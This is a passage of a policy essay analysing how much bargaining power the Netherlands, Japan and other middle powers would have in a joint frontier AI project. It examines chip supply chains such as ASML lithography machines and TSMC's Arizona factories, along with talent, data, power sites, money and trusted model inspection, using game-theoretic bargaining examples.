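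| What the supplier withholds | When the leading state would feel it |
|---|---|
| Wafers, packaging or memory | Within months, as deliveries of new accelerators dry up |
| Photoresist | When the chip factories have used up their stocks |
| New EUV machines | Roughly a year later, when the factories waiting for them should have opened |
| Maintenance of machines already in use | Gradually, over 12–18 months |

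The maintenance figure comes from IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), which reports that a factory's yield, the proportion of its chips that work, falls over that period if nobody services the machines. The estimate for new machines is based on TSMC's schedule in Arizona, where it is fitting out a factory in late 2026 that should reach volume production in the third quarter of 2027. The other two rows are based on how factories use each product.

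Chips already in data centres would keep working in all four cases, and the United States, which has most of them, could move some to more urgent work. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. It puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world total that Stanford HAI reports. Redirecting compute from other uses would be expensive, because it would take capacity away from paying customers, but it would give the leader time. A threat to withhold chips or machines works best against a leader that expects to need many more of them soon.

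The other limit on a supplier's bargaining power is reverse dependence, its own reliance on the state it supplies. ASML relies heavily on the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, another subsidiary develops inspection tools in San Jose, and its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The machines also contain chips that American companies designed. Much of this reliance goes back to the 1990s. When Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it, and tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. The consortium welcomed ASML, which got a licence to make EUV machines and then bought the leading American lithography company. The Netherlands' monopoly depends on technology that the United States helped to develop and can still regulate.

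### The dispute over lithography exports, 2022–2024

The United States wanted to slow China's production of advanced chips. Exports of EUV machines to China had been controlled since 2019, but Chinese factories could still buy ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light and can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. The United States wanted to stop those sales too.

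The Dutch government had no such plan. Its strategy towards China aimed to reduce Dutch dependence on Chinese imports, and export controls would cost the Netherlands a great deal. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union, and China bought 70% of the DUV immersion machines ASML sold that year. The Dutch also objected to American companies selling China equipment for depositing and etching layers of material, which helped Chinese factories manage without EUV. If ASML had to give up sales, the Dutch wanted American firms to give some up as well.

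The United States could act without Dutch consent in two ways. American export law normally covers a foreign-made product only if its American content exceeds a set share of its value, called the de minimis threshold. By setting the threshold at 0%, Washington could claim authority over any machine with a single American part. The foreign direct product rule goes further and covers goods that foreign companies make using American technology or software. A former American official described this rule to Dylan as a "pistol on the table".

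| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts its own exports of 11 types of chipmaking equipment and asks allies to follow |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV machines with Prime Minister Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands introduces licensing for ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion models |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands issues licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024 |
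| October 2023 | The United States sets the threshold at 0% for two older ASML models |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two of the advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands introduces its own licensing for the older models, and the American rule no longer applies to them |
| December 2024 | The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

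Both governments separated advanced models from older ones by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine lines up each new pattern with the one beneath. The Dutch rule of 2023 covered machines accurate to 1.50 nanometres or better, and the American rule covered those between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres that were bound for advanced chip production. Japan, home of ASML's rival Nikon, reached its own understanding with the United States in January 2023 and began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July.

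Several things in this sequence look like signs of Dutch leverage. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American companies, Lam Research most of all, and Alan Estevez, the official in charge of them, publicly called them a "down payment" to show allies that the United States had "skin in the game". The Dutch then took five months to follow with their own controls, and ASML used the licences that followed, reportedly shipping 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch in one way, because they could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them.

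Dylan finds that the Dutch achieved less than this suggests. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to set back Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. The Dutch revoked the licences after American officials complained about how many machines ASML was shipping. The sales had surprised the Dutch government too, so it did not fully control the company its influence depended on.

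The interviews also show why the United States waited to use its stronger rule. Some officials worried that foreign companies would redesign their products without American parts, which would weaken American leverage later. Most attributed the delay to the Biden administration's belief that allies cooperate better when they aren't coerced, and several regretted not pushing harder. None of the former American officials mentioned fearing Dutch retaliation.

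This is the best evidence available on whether a chokepoint gives its owner a say, but it has weaknesses. Former officials have an interest in remembering that they were in control, and nobody outside the two governments can check their accounts against the deal, which is unpublished. The claim that the Dutch acted under pressure is well supported, since it fits both the interviews and the order of events, but the only evidence that nobody in Washington feared retaliation is what former officials remember.

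The Netherlands' weak alternative to a deal explains most of the outcome. If the talks had failed, the United States could have imposed much the same restrictions by itself, so ASML would probably not have kept selling freely to China. The Netherlands was therefore bargaining over when the controls came, who issued the licences and how much the dispute damaged the alliance, and it gained something on those points.

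Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if three conditions hold: the leading state cannot easily replace the chokepoint, it would lose more than the middle power if supplies stopped, and the middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough to matter. ASML meets the first condition. It probably fails the second, because ASML would lose its business if it halted EUV deliveries. That balance could shift, since ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year and Dylan expects it to become a key bottleneck as demand for compute grows. The third condition is the hardest for a small country that also depends on American finance and military protection.

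The Netherlands would have more bargaining power as a contributor to a joint AI project than it had when it resisted an American ban on sales. In 2022 the United States wanted ASML to stop selling certain machines to China, and American law can forbid such sales. A joint project would want ASML to deliver its machines early, send engineers and share what they know, and export rules cannot compel any of that. Washington could threaten to cut off the light sources ASML gets from San Diego, but that would hold up the machines the project needed. The Netherlands would still have to ask for something Washington would rather grant than fight over.

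Dylan's interviewees were describing the restraint of one administration. In 2026 members of Congress from both parties backed the MATCH Act, which would make countries such as the Netherlands and Japan tighten their export rules or face American restrictions on their products. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that the bill would stop ASML from selling or servicing machines in China, and puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "we will not simply be told what to do". He said the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce the law if it passed, and would consider countermeasures with the European Union (Bakolia, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip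 Battle*, 2026). In November lawmakers were discussing whether to attach the bill to December's annual defence legislation.

ASML has less to lose in China than it used to. China accounted for 33% of its revenue in 2025 and 23% of its system sales in the third quarter of 2026, and the company expects about 20% for all of 2026. Giving way would therefore hurt the Dutch less than before, but Beijing has threatened to retaliate over the act, so they may face losses either way.

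### Chip factories in Arizona

The suppliers' position also depends on how many chips the leading state can make at home. On 4 December 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the United States had made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips it used, and that the share would rise to 40% and then 50%. The hoped-for increase depends mostly on TSMC's site in Phoenix. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) describes a plan to invest $265 billion in ten factories, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. In 2024 the American government agreed to support the first three factories with up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans.

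| Factory | Chip generation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4-nanometre | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3-nanometre | Building complete; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2-nanometre and its successor, A16 | Under construction; production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not given | Construction began in March 2026 |
| Fifth | Not given | Construction began on 4 December 2026; no public production date |

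TSMC's first Arizona factory is increasing its output and making a profit, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Apple expects it to produce more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, and AMD has shipped millions of its server processors. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) warns against adding these numbers together, because the chips differ in size and the figures cover different periods. The figures also exclude AI accelerators, so they are of little use for estimating how many accelerators a joint project could get from Phoenix.

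Packaging is the most immediate limit. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so it still has to send processors made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging before they can go into a data centre. The Arizona factories also lag behind the Taiwanese ones. TSMC began high-volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, nearly all of it in Taiwan, while the second Arizona factory will start producing the previous generation in 2027. TSMC is developing nearly 20 factories and packaging plants, 13 of them in Taiwan.

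TSMC's Arizona plant also shows how long it takes to replace a supplier. TSMC announced the project in 2020, broke ground the next year and reached volume production at the end of 2024. It already knew how to make the chips and had public money behind it, yet it needed about four years, the same delay that the gas study used for building new pipelines. A state without TSMC's help would almost certainly need longer.

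The factories in Phoenix improve the American fallback because Taiwan's government could not cut off their output directly, and some production would survive a blockade of the island. But TSMC still runs them. Wei has said that TSMC would also have to operate any factory it built with Terafab, the chip factory project that Elon Musk is developing with Tesla and SpaceX. Musk has said that Terafab will operate its own factories. Volume production is planned for the second half of 2028, though he admits that the schedule is very uncertain. If Terafab or Intel could match TSMC, the United States would have a supplier of its own as well as factories on its soil.

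The Netherlands and Japan lose no bargaining power when chip production moves to Arizona, because every new factory there needs ASML's machines and Japanese photoresist. They might even gain some. If a project has a leader and three foreign suppliers and fails without any one of them, the Shapley value gives each a quarter of the project's value. If the leader completely takes over one supplier's step, the three remaining players get a third each, so the other two suppliers each gain as much as the leader. Taiwan therefore has the most to lose from American reshoring, and it is also missing from MacAskill's list of founding members.

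### Better algorithms and the value of chips

The chip industry would matter less to a joint project if AI could advance without more chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, but that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, a figure that lawmakers have used as a threshold for the most powerful models.

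Some AI models differ in ability even though they learned to predict text equally well in their first stage of training. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家, 2026), a summary on a Chinese technology news site, gives examples. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same score for predicting text, yet rose from 130 to 133 and then 140 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also predicted text equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o1 scored 142.5. The differences came from later training with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and adjusts according to how well it does.

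Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the compute after two years. This lowers the bargaining value of any fixed number of chips for suppliers. A middle power with few chips could reach today's frontier with less compute, though the leader would have moved ahead by then. A leader cut off from new chips could also keep improving its models on the ones it has, so withholding chips would take longer to hurt it.

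But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With labour fixed, halving the compute would slow progress by about 27%, and a supplier would have to remove almost four fifths of the leader's research compute to halve its pace. The effect could well be larger, because AI agents now do much of the labour and they run on chips too.

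Tadepalli's own argument is about how Anthropic sped up its research. The evaluator METR had attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, but Tadepalli finds that AI's share falls below half once the model accounts for the extra compute a company would sensibly buy as its researchers became more productive. If that is right, a leader whose research is accelerating will want more chips, and its suppliers will gain bargaining power even while most of the visible progress comes from algorithms. The equation is only one way to model research, though Tadepalli argues that the main result does not depend on it.

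Many new algorithms also help large developers more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A leader with most of the chips could share such a technique with its allies and still keep most of its advantage, because partners with few chips would get only part of the benefit.

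## Talent, data, sites, electricity, money and trust

A partner without a chip industry can still contribute people, data, land, electricity, money or a reputation for honest checking. Most of these are easier to get elsewhere than a lithography machine, and governments control some of them only loosely.

### Talent

Abecassis and colleagues base their hopes for recruitment on the finding that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They took the 100 most-cited people tagged "machine learning" on Google Scholar on 25 October 2025. Meeting either condition was enough, so an American professor in London counts towards the 87. The other 13 are Americans and Chinese who work in America or China.

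They do not say how many of the 87 passed only the origin test, but larger samples give an idea of how much that test matters. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and uses the country of each researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin. In March 2026 The Economist applied the same method to almost 4,000 authors from the 2025 meeting.

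| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 50% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 12% |
| First degree elsewhere | 51% | 38% |
| Working in China | 11% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 32% |
| Working elsewhere | 30% | 31% |
| First degree elsewhere, now working in the United States | about 25% | about 10% |

In 2019 about 55% of the authors would have passed at least one of the memo's two tests, but only 30% worked outside the United States and China. The last row shows the group that middle powers could hope to "call home" from American employers. Its share of the total fell by more than half in six years. Some of that fall may only reflect who publishes, since The Economist notes that Chinese researchers have strong career reasons to present at conferences, while America's best people increasingly work in secretive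 laboratories. No middle power has a large share of the authors. South Korea, Britain and Germany rank next after the United States and China, with about 4% each.

Citation rankings are also a poor guide to whom a project should hire. A project mostly needs people who have recently trained frontier models, whereas citations accumulate over a career. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that most of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2022 were in the later stages of their careers or retired. Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist, told Nature that raw citation counts are "crude metrics" that some researchers have learnt to manipulate. Famous researchers might still be useful as founders, because Leicht expects researchers to judge a project by who leads it.

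No democratic government can order its citizens home from a job abroad. China has more power over its citizens and has tried to attract them back with salaries of over 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in their sample who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China and three in other countries. The 87 had stayed through visa delays, a pandemic and a series of espionage cases, many of which collapsed.

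But the few who returned made a difference. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, and many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models. A coalition of middle powers might therefore do well with a handful of the right people, and Leicht's plan starts with about seven.

Governments can also use visas to influence where researchers go. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the inflow of AI talent to the United States is 89% below its 2017 level and fell by 80% in the last year alone. Middle powers have hardly benefited. The institute's 2025 figures, which exclude China, show that Canada, Germany and India each lost more AI researchers than they gained, and that Britain gained only a few. The United States still gained more than any other country covered.

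Leicht puts the cost of staffing a rival project at about $65 billion over four years.

| Group | People | Cost over four years | Average per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | about 7 | $2.5 billion | about $90 million |
| Senior researchers | about 150 | $10 billion | about $17 million |
| Technical staff | about 3,000 | $40 billion | about $3.3 million |
| Replacing shares that recruits give up | | at least $10 billion | |

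The pay is so high because a government project, which cannot offer shares that might soar in value, has to pay in cash what American laboratories pay partly in stock. The row for senior researchers looks too expensive by Leicht's own reckoning, since the $5–8 million a year each that Leicht suggests would come to $3–5 billion. The third row affects the total most, and it depends on how many engineers a laboratory still needs.

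AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so that number may be falling. Leicht expects AI agents to outnumber people at frontier developers in 2027, leaving the people to come up with ideas and decide what to try. If agents meant the project needed only half the technical staff, it would save about $20 billion but would spend some of that on running the agents.

AI agents weaken the middle powers' position. These countries have many competent engineers. Stanford HAI counts about 133,000 AI authors and inventors in Germany, Britain, Canada and France together, compared with 220,000 in the United States. But agents can replace much of what a good engineer does. They cannot replace the judgement of someone who has led the training of a frontier model, and few such people work in the middle powers. Agents also shift control from individuals to the companies that own the agents, and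 to those companies' government. The United States shut down Fable 5 over a weekend, whereas it has no power to recall a German engineer from Berlin. Even strong companies outside the United States and China rely on foreign models. South Korea excluded its internet company Naver from a national competition to build a home-grown model because Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026, *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*).

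Hiring from frontier laboratories may also become less useful. Recruits bring unpublished methods with them, which Leicht likens to a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. But the laboratories increasingly keep their teams apart, so each person who leaves knows less.

In a project led by the United States, allied governments could hardly use talent to bargain, because American companies can hire allied citizens directly. Security rules might change that. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and as many earned theirs in the United States. If a joint project refused to clear Chinese-born researchers for its most sensitive work, it would need many replacements, and allied governments that vetted candidates quickly would have some leverage.

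### Data

Developers first train frontier models on text that anyone can copy from the internet. They still need it because AI-generated text has not replaced real text at this stage of training, according to Stanford HAI. But public text gives a government almost no bargaining power, because blocking access to its country's websites would not take back the copies developers already hold.

Carefully selecting training data can partly make up for a model's smaller size. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and matches it on several benchmarks, largely because its makers removed duplicates and poor material from the training data. But OLMo 3 scored only 78% on a 2025 mathematics contest where the other models in the comparison scored above 91%. Still, any partner with skilled staff can clean data, which makes it even harder to charge a high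 price for raw text.

Expert data is scarcer. Developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write model answers and grade AI answers. A partner could save the project time by contributing a large collection of this data. But governments own little of it, and a developer with enough money can hire its own experts in any country. The contribution is therefore worth roughly what it would cost to commission the data again.

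A project cannot commission thirty years of patients' health records, but a government that runs a national health service can grant or refuse access to its own. These records would be most valuable for discovering drugs or diagnosing disease. The leading companies built their general models without national health records, so a government that withheld them would slow a project's medical work but have little effect on the rest.

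Industrial data could become more important as AI moves into robots, since the internet has little information about how to handle parts on a production line. South Korea and Germany have many factories that could record this data, but companies own the machines and decide where to use them. Hyundai plans to make its Atlas robots at a factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028, reaching 150,000 a year by 2029. It also intends to use an Nvidia model for its self-driving systems. Much of what its robots learn could therefore end up in the United States without any decision by the Korean government.

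Control over data also depends on who runs the servers. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, points out that the US CLOUD Act applies to data stored abroad on American-owned servers. The act lets American investigators demand particular records. It doesn't give anyone the right to train a model on them, but a state that wants to bargain with its health data would still be safer storing it on servers that no American company owns.

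A partner that hands over a dataset has little left to bargain with, because the others can copy it. It could instead keep the data at home and use federated learning, in which each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. Abecassis and colleagues cite a collaboration between the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol as evidence that countries can pool computing power this way without moving sensitive data. The finished model would still contain what it had learnt from the partner's data, so the partner would keep leverage only over future models.

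### Sites and electricity

Leicht's project would need data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts. That is between a sixth and a fifth of the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in 2025, which Stanford HAI puts at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State uses at its peak. Leicht would spread the project over several countries. Besides Australia, France and the Nordic countries, the candidates include Spain and Portugal, for their renewable power, and former industrial areas in Germany, and perhaps Britain, that still have strong grid connections.

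A host that could connect a site to the grid a year before its competitors would have a much better offer than one with cheap power. At $60 per megawatt-hour, 5.5 gigawatts running all year would cost about $2.9 billion. Leicht budgets $3 billion for electricity over four years, which makes sense only if most of the chips arrive late. But even at full load for all four years, the bill would be under 3% of the project's total cost. Half-price power would save the project about $1.4 billion a year, while Leicht has put the cost of six months' delay at about $100 billion.

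Few grids can do that quickly. In South Korea, more than half of the grid projects planned by KEPCO, the country's largest utility, are delayed, mostly by slow permitting. Draudt-Véjares and Lee think this casts doubt on whether the country can build the data centres it has promised. Governments can speed things up in an emergency, as Germany did when it built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months after Russia cut its supplies in 2022. A government that promised similar speed for data centres would offer something private developers cannot provide themselves.

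The likely hosts would bring different things besides electricity. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have some of the world's largest announced sites and the money to pay for them, but few AI researchers, around 3,000 each. Neither MacAskill nor Leicht lists them as members. They also need American permission to import the best chips, which would give the United States leverage over their data centres even before they opened. Norway has plenty of hydroelectric power, but Leicht would offer it cooperation without founding membership. Canada and Australia are in a better position, since both plans include them as founders. When negotiating with one side, either country could point to the other side as an alternative, as long as it was actually willing to join that side.

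Hosts compete with one another, however, so each host's power depends on how many others could do the same job. In the earlier example, two interchangeable hosts each got 8.3% of the project's value when they negotiated separately, and a third in total when they negotiated as a pair. Splitting the work across countries makes hosts easier to replace. A project can spread some training over several sites and run the finished models almost anywhere, though Abecassis and colleagues expect large concentrations of chips in one place to keep some advantage.

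Hosting gives a country little bargaining power before the data centre is built and much more afterwards, when the chips are on its territory, subject to its laws and dependent on its grid. Its government could then cut off the power, close the site or refuse to let the equipment leave, though these threats would be weaker if the owner could disable the chips from abroad. The other partners therefore have good reason to settle the terms before construction.

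### Money

Money alone gives allied governments little bargaining power with the United States. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), more than 23 times what they invested in China. The big technology companies also pay for data centres out of their own earnings.

| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in American AI, 2025 | $286 billion | One year |
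| Leicht's project | about $125 billion a year | Average over four years |
| South Korea's National Growth Fund | 100 trillion won, about $70 billion | The whole fund, not only AI |
| European Union's gigafactories | over €20 billion in 2025 plans, about €30 billion by November 2026 | Five planned sites at first, later seven |

The Korean figure comes from *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026), the earlier European figure from Abecassis and colleagues, and the later one from The Brussels Times. Even if South Korea and the European Union put all the money in the last two rows into a joint project, it would cover less than a year of Leicht's plan. They have also promised that money to companies and regions at home.

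Money is easy to replace, so it gives allies little bargaining power unless the project's leader has trouble getting it. Suppose allies lent a US-led project $50 billion at 3% interest when private lenders would have charged 8%. Their real contribution would be the $2.5 billion a year the project saved in interest, which is far less than the amount lent. If they bought shares at the market price instead, they would save it nothing. A grant would be worth the full amount, but parliaments rarely vote for grants of that size to a foreign-led project.

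The leader would want allies' money more in some circumstances. Investors might lose their enthusiasm for AI, leaving companies with half-built data centres and large debts. The American government might want its own project that Congress refused to fund, and it could not spend the wealth of American technology companies instead. Allies could also guarantee purchases, which would bring in revenue and help a project raise private money. And they might pay for things that investors neglect, such as safety research or secure buildings. In each case the allies would have to wait for the right moment, and a government that has already promised its money cannot threaten to withhold it.

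Money is much harder to replace in a project without the United States. Private investors elsewhere could cover little of the cost at first, and Leicht thinks that no single government could pay for the project alone. Funding from large treasuries such as Germany's would be close to essential. Leicht notes that Germany has already taken on special debt packages of roughly similar size, and that it would share the cost of this project with many more partners.

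### Trust

A government could also offer credible checks of a project's work. Tran develops this idea for "technological swing states", the paper's term for middle powers that have technical ability and no exclusive loyalty to either the United States or China.

The argument starts from the fact that even a developer with full access to an AI model's weights often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep secret what they do know. Regulators have therefore turned to procedures such as audits, certificates and incident reports. Tran compares this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs after clinical trials without knowing exactly how each drug works. This gives authority to whoever runs a procedure that others trust. Since the great powers cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI, a capable state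 on good terms with both sides could do some of the checking and translate between their rules.

Tran gives three examples. South Korea delays choosing sides. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, it exempted Samsung and SK Hynix so they could keep sending American equipment to their Chinese factories. Singapore cooperates with each power on selected subjects, and has published a governance framework that industry groups use as a template. India shapes the language of international agreements, and used its 2023 G20 presidency to put more emphasis on development.

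None of these examples involves either great power relying on a third country to inspect the other's AI. The Korean exemptions are better evidence of Korea's position in memory chips than of its reputation, and by mid-2025 American officials were signalling that they might withdraw the exemptions. Singapore's framework has spread, but companies can adopt a template without accepting Singapore's judgment of a frontier model. Tran acknowledges that the study covers only three countries and does not fully establish causes. It also looks only at countries that gained some influence, so it cannot be used to estimate how often states in the same position gained none.

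Draudt-Véjares and Lee read South Korea's behaviour differently. They argue that Seoul's strategy is to gain leverage by integrating itself into the American AI industry, not to choose sides, go it alone or practise "strategic ambiguity". In October 2025 the two governments agreed to cooperate in areas ranging from chips to standards. That month Nvidia's chief executive promised South Korea 260,000 advanced chips by 2030, which is less than a tenth of what Leicht's project would need but much more than most countries can expect. This account fits the recent record better. It also makes South Korea a less plausible referee, since China has little reason to accept the judgement of an American ally whose biggest companies supply Nvidia.

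South Korea might still be useful as an ally that inspects AI models, which a joint project would need first. In *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (2025), RAND researcher Harold lists the country's advanced models, experts and ability to shape international standards among the reasons for Washington to cooperate with it. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* is more cautious, treating control of standards and certification as something South Korea has yet to achieve. An opinion article in The Korea Times argues that middle powers can bring others together without seeming to serve a superpower's interests. That may help in arranging meetings, but inspecting a model also takes skilled testers, computing power and access to the developer's systems. Britain has a head start in inspection because the taskforce it set up for that purpose became the world's first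 AI safety institute.

The leader cannot supply this kind of trust for itself. If foreign governments suspected that an American-led project had hidden a back door in its models, an American certificate would not reassure them. Outside inspectors might, and the project could then sell to buyers who would otherwise stay away. But several countries could provide the inspectors. Suppose an outside certificate adds 12 units to the project's value. If only one country can provide it, the Shapley value gives that country and the leader 6 units each. If three countries can, each gets 1 and the leader gets 9. Trusted countries would therefore do better to set up a joint inspection body than to compete for the work. A joint body would also be harder to dismiss as dependent on any one government.

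### How the inputs compare

A partner that uses its leverage can lose it sooner. Liu describes how South Korea built up its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. The table therefore gives how long a partner could expect to keep an advantage if the others started looking for a replacement now. It ranks inputs from strongest to weakest, mainly by how hard they are to replace, and assumes a project led by the United States except where noted. The United States controls the second and third inputs.

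| Input | How easily others can replace it | Can a government withhold it? | How long the leverage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Nobody else makes them | Yes, by refusing export licences, though American rules also apply | Probably a decade |
| Finished AI chips | Few alternatives, and none at the same scale | Yes, by export controls | Years |
| Leading AI agents | A handful of companies, mostly American | Yes, and almost overnight | Until a project has good agents of its own |
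| Chip fabrication and packaging | Hard; a new factory takes about four years | Yes, though companies own the factories | Until the end of the decade, then less |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three makers, with little spare capacity | Yes, by refusing export licences | As long as the shortage lasts |
| Photoresist | Several firms, mostly in one country | Yes, if Japan blocks all its firms at once | Until buyers develop other suppliers |
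| Researchers with recent frontier experience | Very few people | Hardly; governments can only pay them or refuse visas | A year or two, as their knowledge ages |
| Sites with a ready grid connection | Several countries compete | Yes, through permits and physical control | Weak before construction, strong afterwards |
| Trusted inspection | Several countries could do it, but not the leader | Yes | As long as the inspectors keep their reputation |
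| Health records | Impossible to recreate, but useful mainly in medicine | Yes, where the state holds them | Until the project has copied them or learnt from them |
| Industrial data | Depends on the industry | Rarely; companies own it | Until others collect their own |
| Money | Easily, unless the project excludes the United States | Yes | Until the partner has paid |
| General engineers | Widely available, and AI agents do more of their work | Hardly | Short and shrinking |
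| Expert-labelled data | Anyone can commission more | Rarely; companies own it | Months |
| Public text | Everyone has it | No | None |

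## Pressure from the leading state, and bargaining as a bloc

A leading state can threaten its allies with export rules, and it may also be able to threaten their access to cloud services, dollar payments and military protection. The Dutch government faced pressure mainly over the American parts and technology in Dutch machines. A supplier that could resist any one of these threats may give in to several at once.

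### Threats across several relationships

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this kind of pressure in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*. They call the dominant state a hegemon and trace its power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate relationships, so that a partner who breaks one agreement also loses the benefits of others. In the model, firms repeatedly buy inputs from suppliers. Each time, the supplier delivers first, and the firm then either pays or keeps the goods without paying. The supplier can recover only part of an unpaid debt, so the firm pays mainly because the supplier would otherwise refuse all its future orders.

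Suppose a foreign company buys chips and cloud services from two American suppliers. If it took a delivery of chips without paying, it would gain 20 but lose future chips worth 50 to it, so it pays. If it did the same with cloud services, it would gain 30 and lose future services worth only 25. The cloud supplier foresees this and refuses to deal with the company. Now suppose the American government gets both suppliers to cut the company off if it cheats either of them. Cheating both would gain it 50 and lose it 75, so both can safely trade with it. The company is better off by 25, and in return the government can demand concessions that cost the company up to 25, such as dropping a Chinese customer.

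Economists call this ceiling a participation constraint. Targets in the model comply voluntarily, and only while the demands cost them less than they gain in return. An ally that already has access to American technology would therefore give in only if doing so cost it less than losing that access. Clayton and colleagues call the largest cost a hegemon can impose in this way its Micro-Power. A hegemon has the most Micro-Power when it controls inputs that many firms use, add a lot of value and have poor substitutes. They give the dollar payment system as an example, and advanced AI chips fit the description just as well.

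Macro-Power, their other term, is the value to the hegemon of what it demands, which can be far greater than the cost to the target. The United States pressed European governments and firms to stop using network equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Such equipment is more useful the more widely others adopt it, so each European buyer who dropped it also made it less attractive in countries that Washington could not pressure. A rival AI project of the middle powers could suffer in the same way. If Washington asked one ally after another not to host the project's data centres or sell it chips early, each might lose little by agreeing and would weigh only its own loss, but together their decisions could end the project.

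The model fits small targets best. Clayton and colleagues assume that every industry contains so many identical firms that cutting one off changes no price or quantity, so the hegemon loses almost nothing by carrying out a threat. This is reasonable for a single European bank that finances trade with Iran, but cutting off ASML or TSMC would hurt the United States as well.

### When a supplier needs protection

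In the earlier example, Nash's formula split a project worth 100 into 80 for the leader and 20 for the supplier. Suppose the leader also protects the supplier from a hostile neighbour, and the supplier values this protection at 30. If protection continues whether or not the talks succeed, the split stays the same. But if the leader makes protection depend on a deal, the supplier's fallback drops from 10 to −20, and the leader's fallback depends on how much it would lose by withdrawing protection.

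| What happens to protection if the talks fail | Fallbacks (leader, supplier) | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| It continues | 70, 10 | 80, 20 |
| The leader withdraws it at no cost to itself | 70, −20 | 95, 5 |
| The leader withdraws it at a cost of 10 to itself | 60, −20 | 90, 10 |
| The leader withdraws it at a cost of 30 to itself | 40, −20 | 80, 20 |

In the second row, the supplier loses three quarters of its share even though it still makes something nobody else can make. In the last row, the threat gains the leader nothing because leaving would hurt both sides equally. If leaving would hurt the leader more than the supplier, the supplier would end up with more than 20. These results assume that the two bargain on equal terms. If the leader could name its price, only the participation constraint would limit it. The leader could then take the supplier's whole share of the project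 and another 20 before the supplier preferred to lose its protection.

Under the outside option principle, the threat also changes the deal only if the supplier expects the leader to carry it out. In the third row, a leader that withdrew after a refusal would have 60, but it could have kept 70 by doing nothing. It would need another reason to withdraw, such as frightening its other allies.

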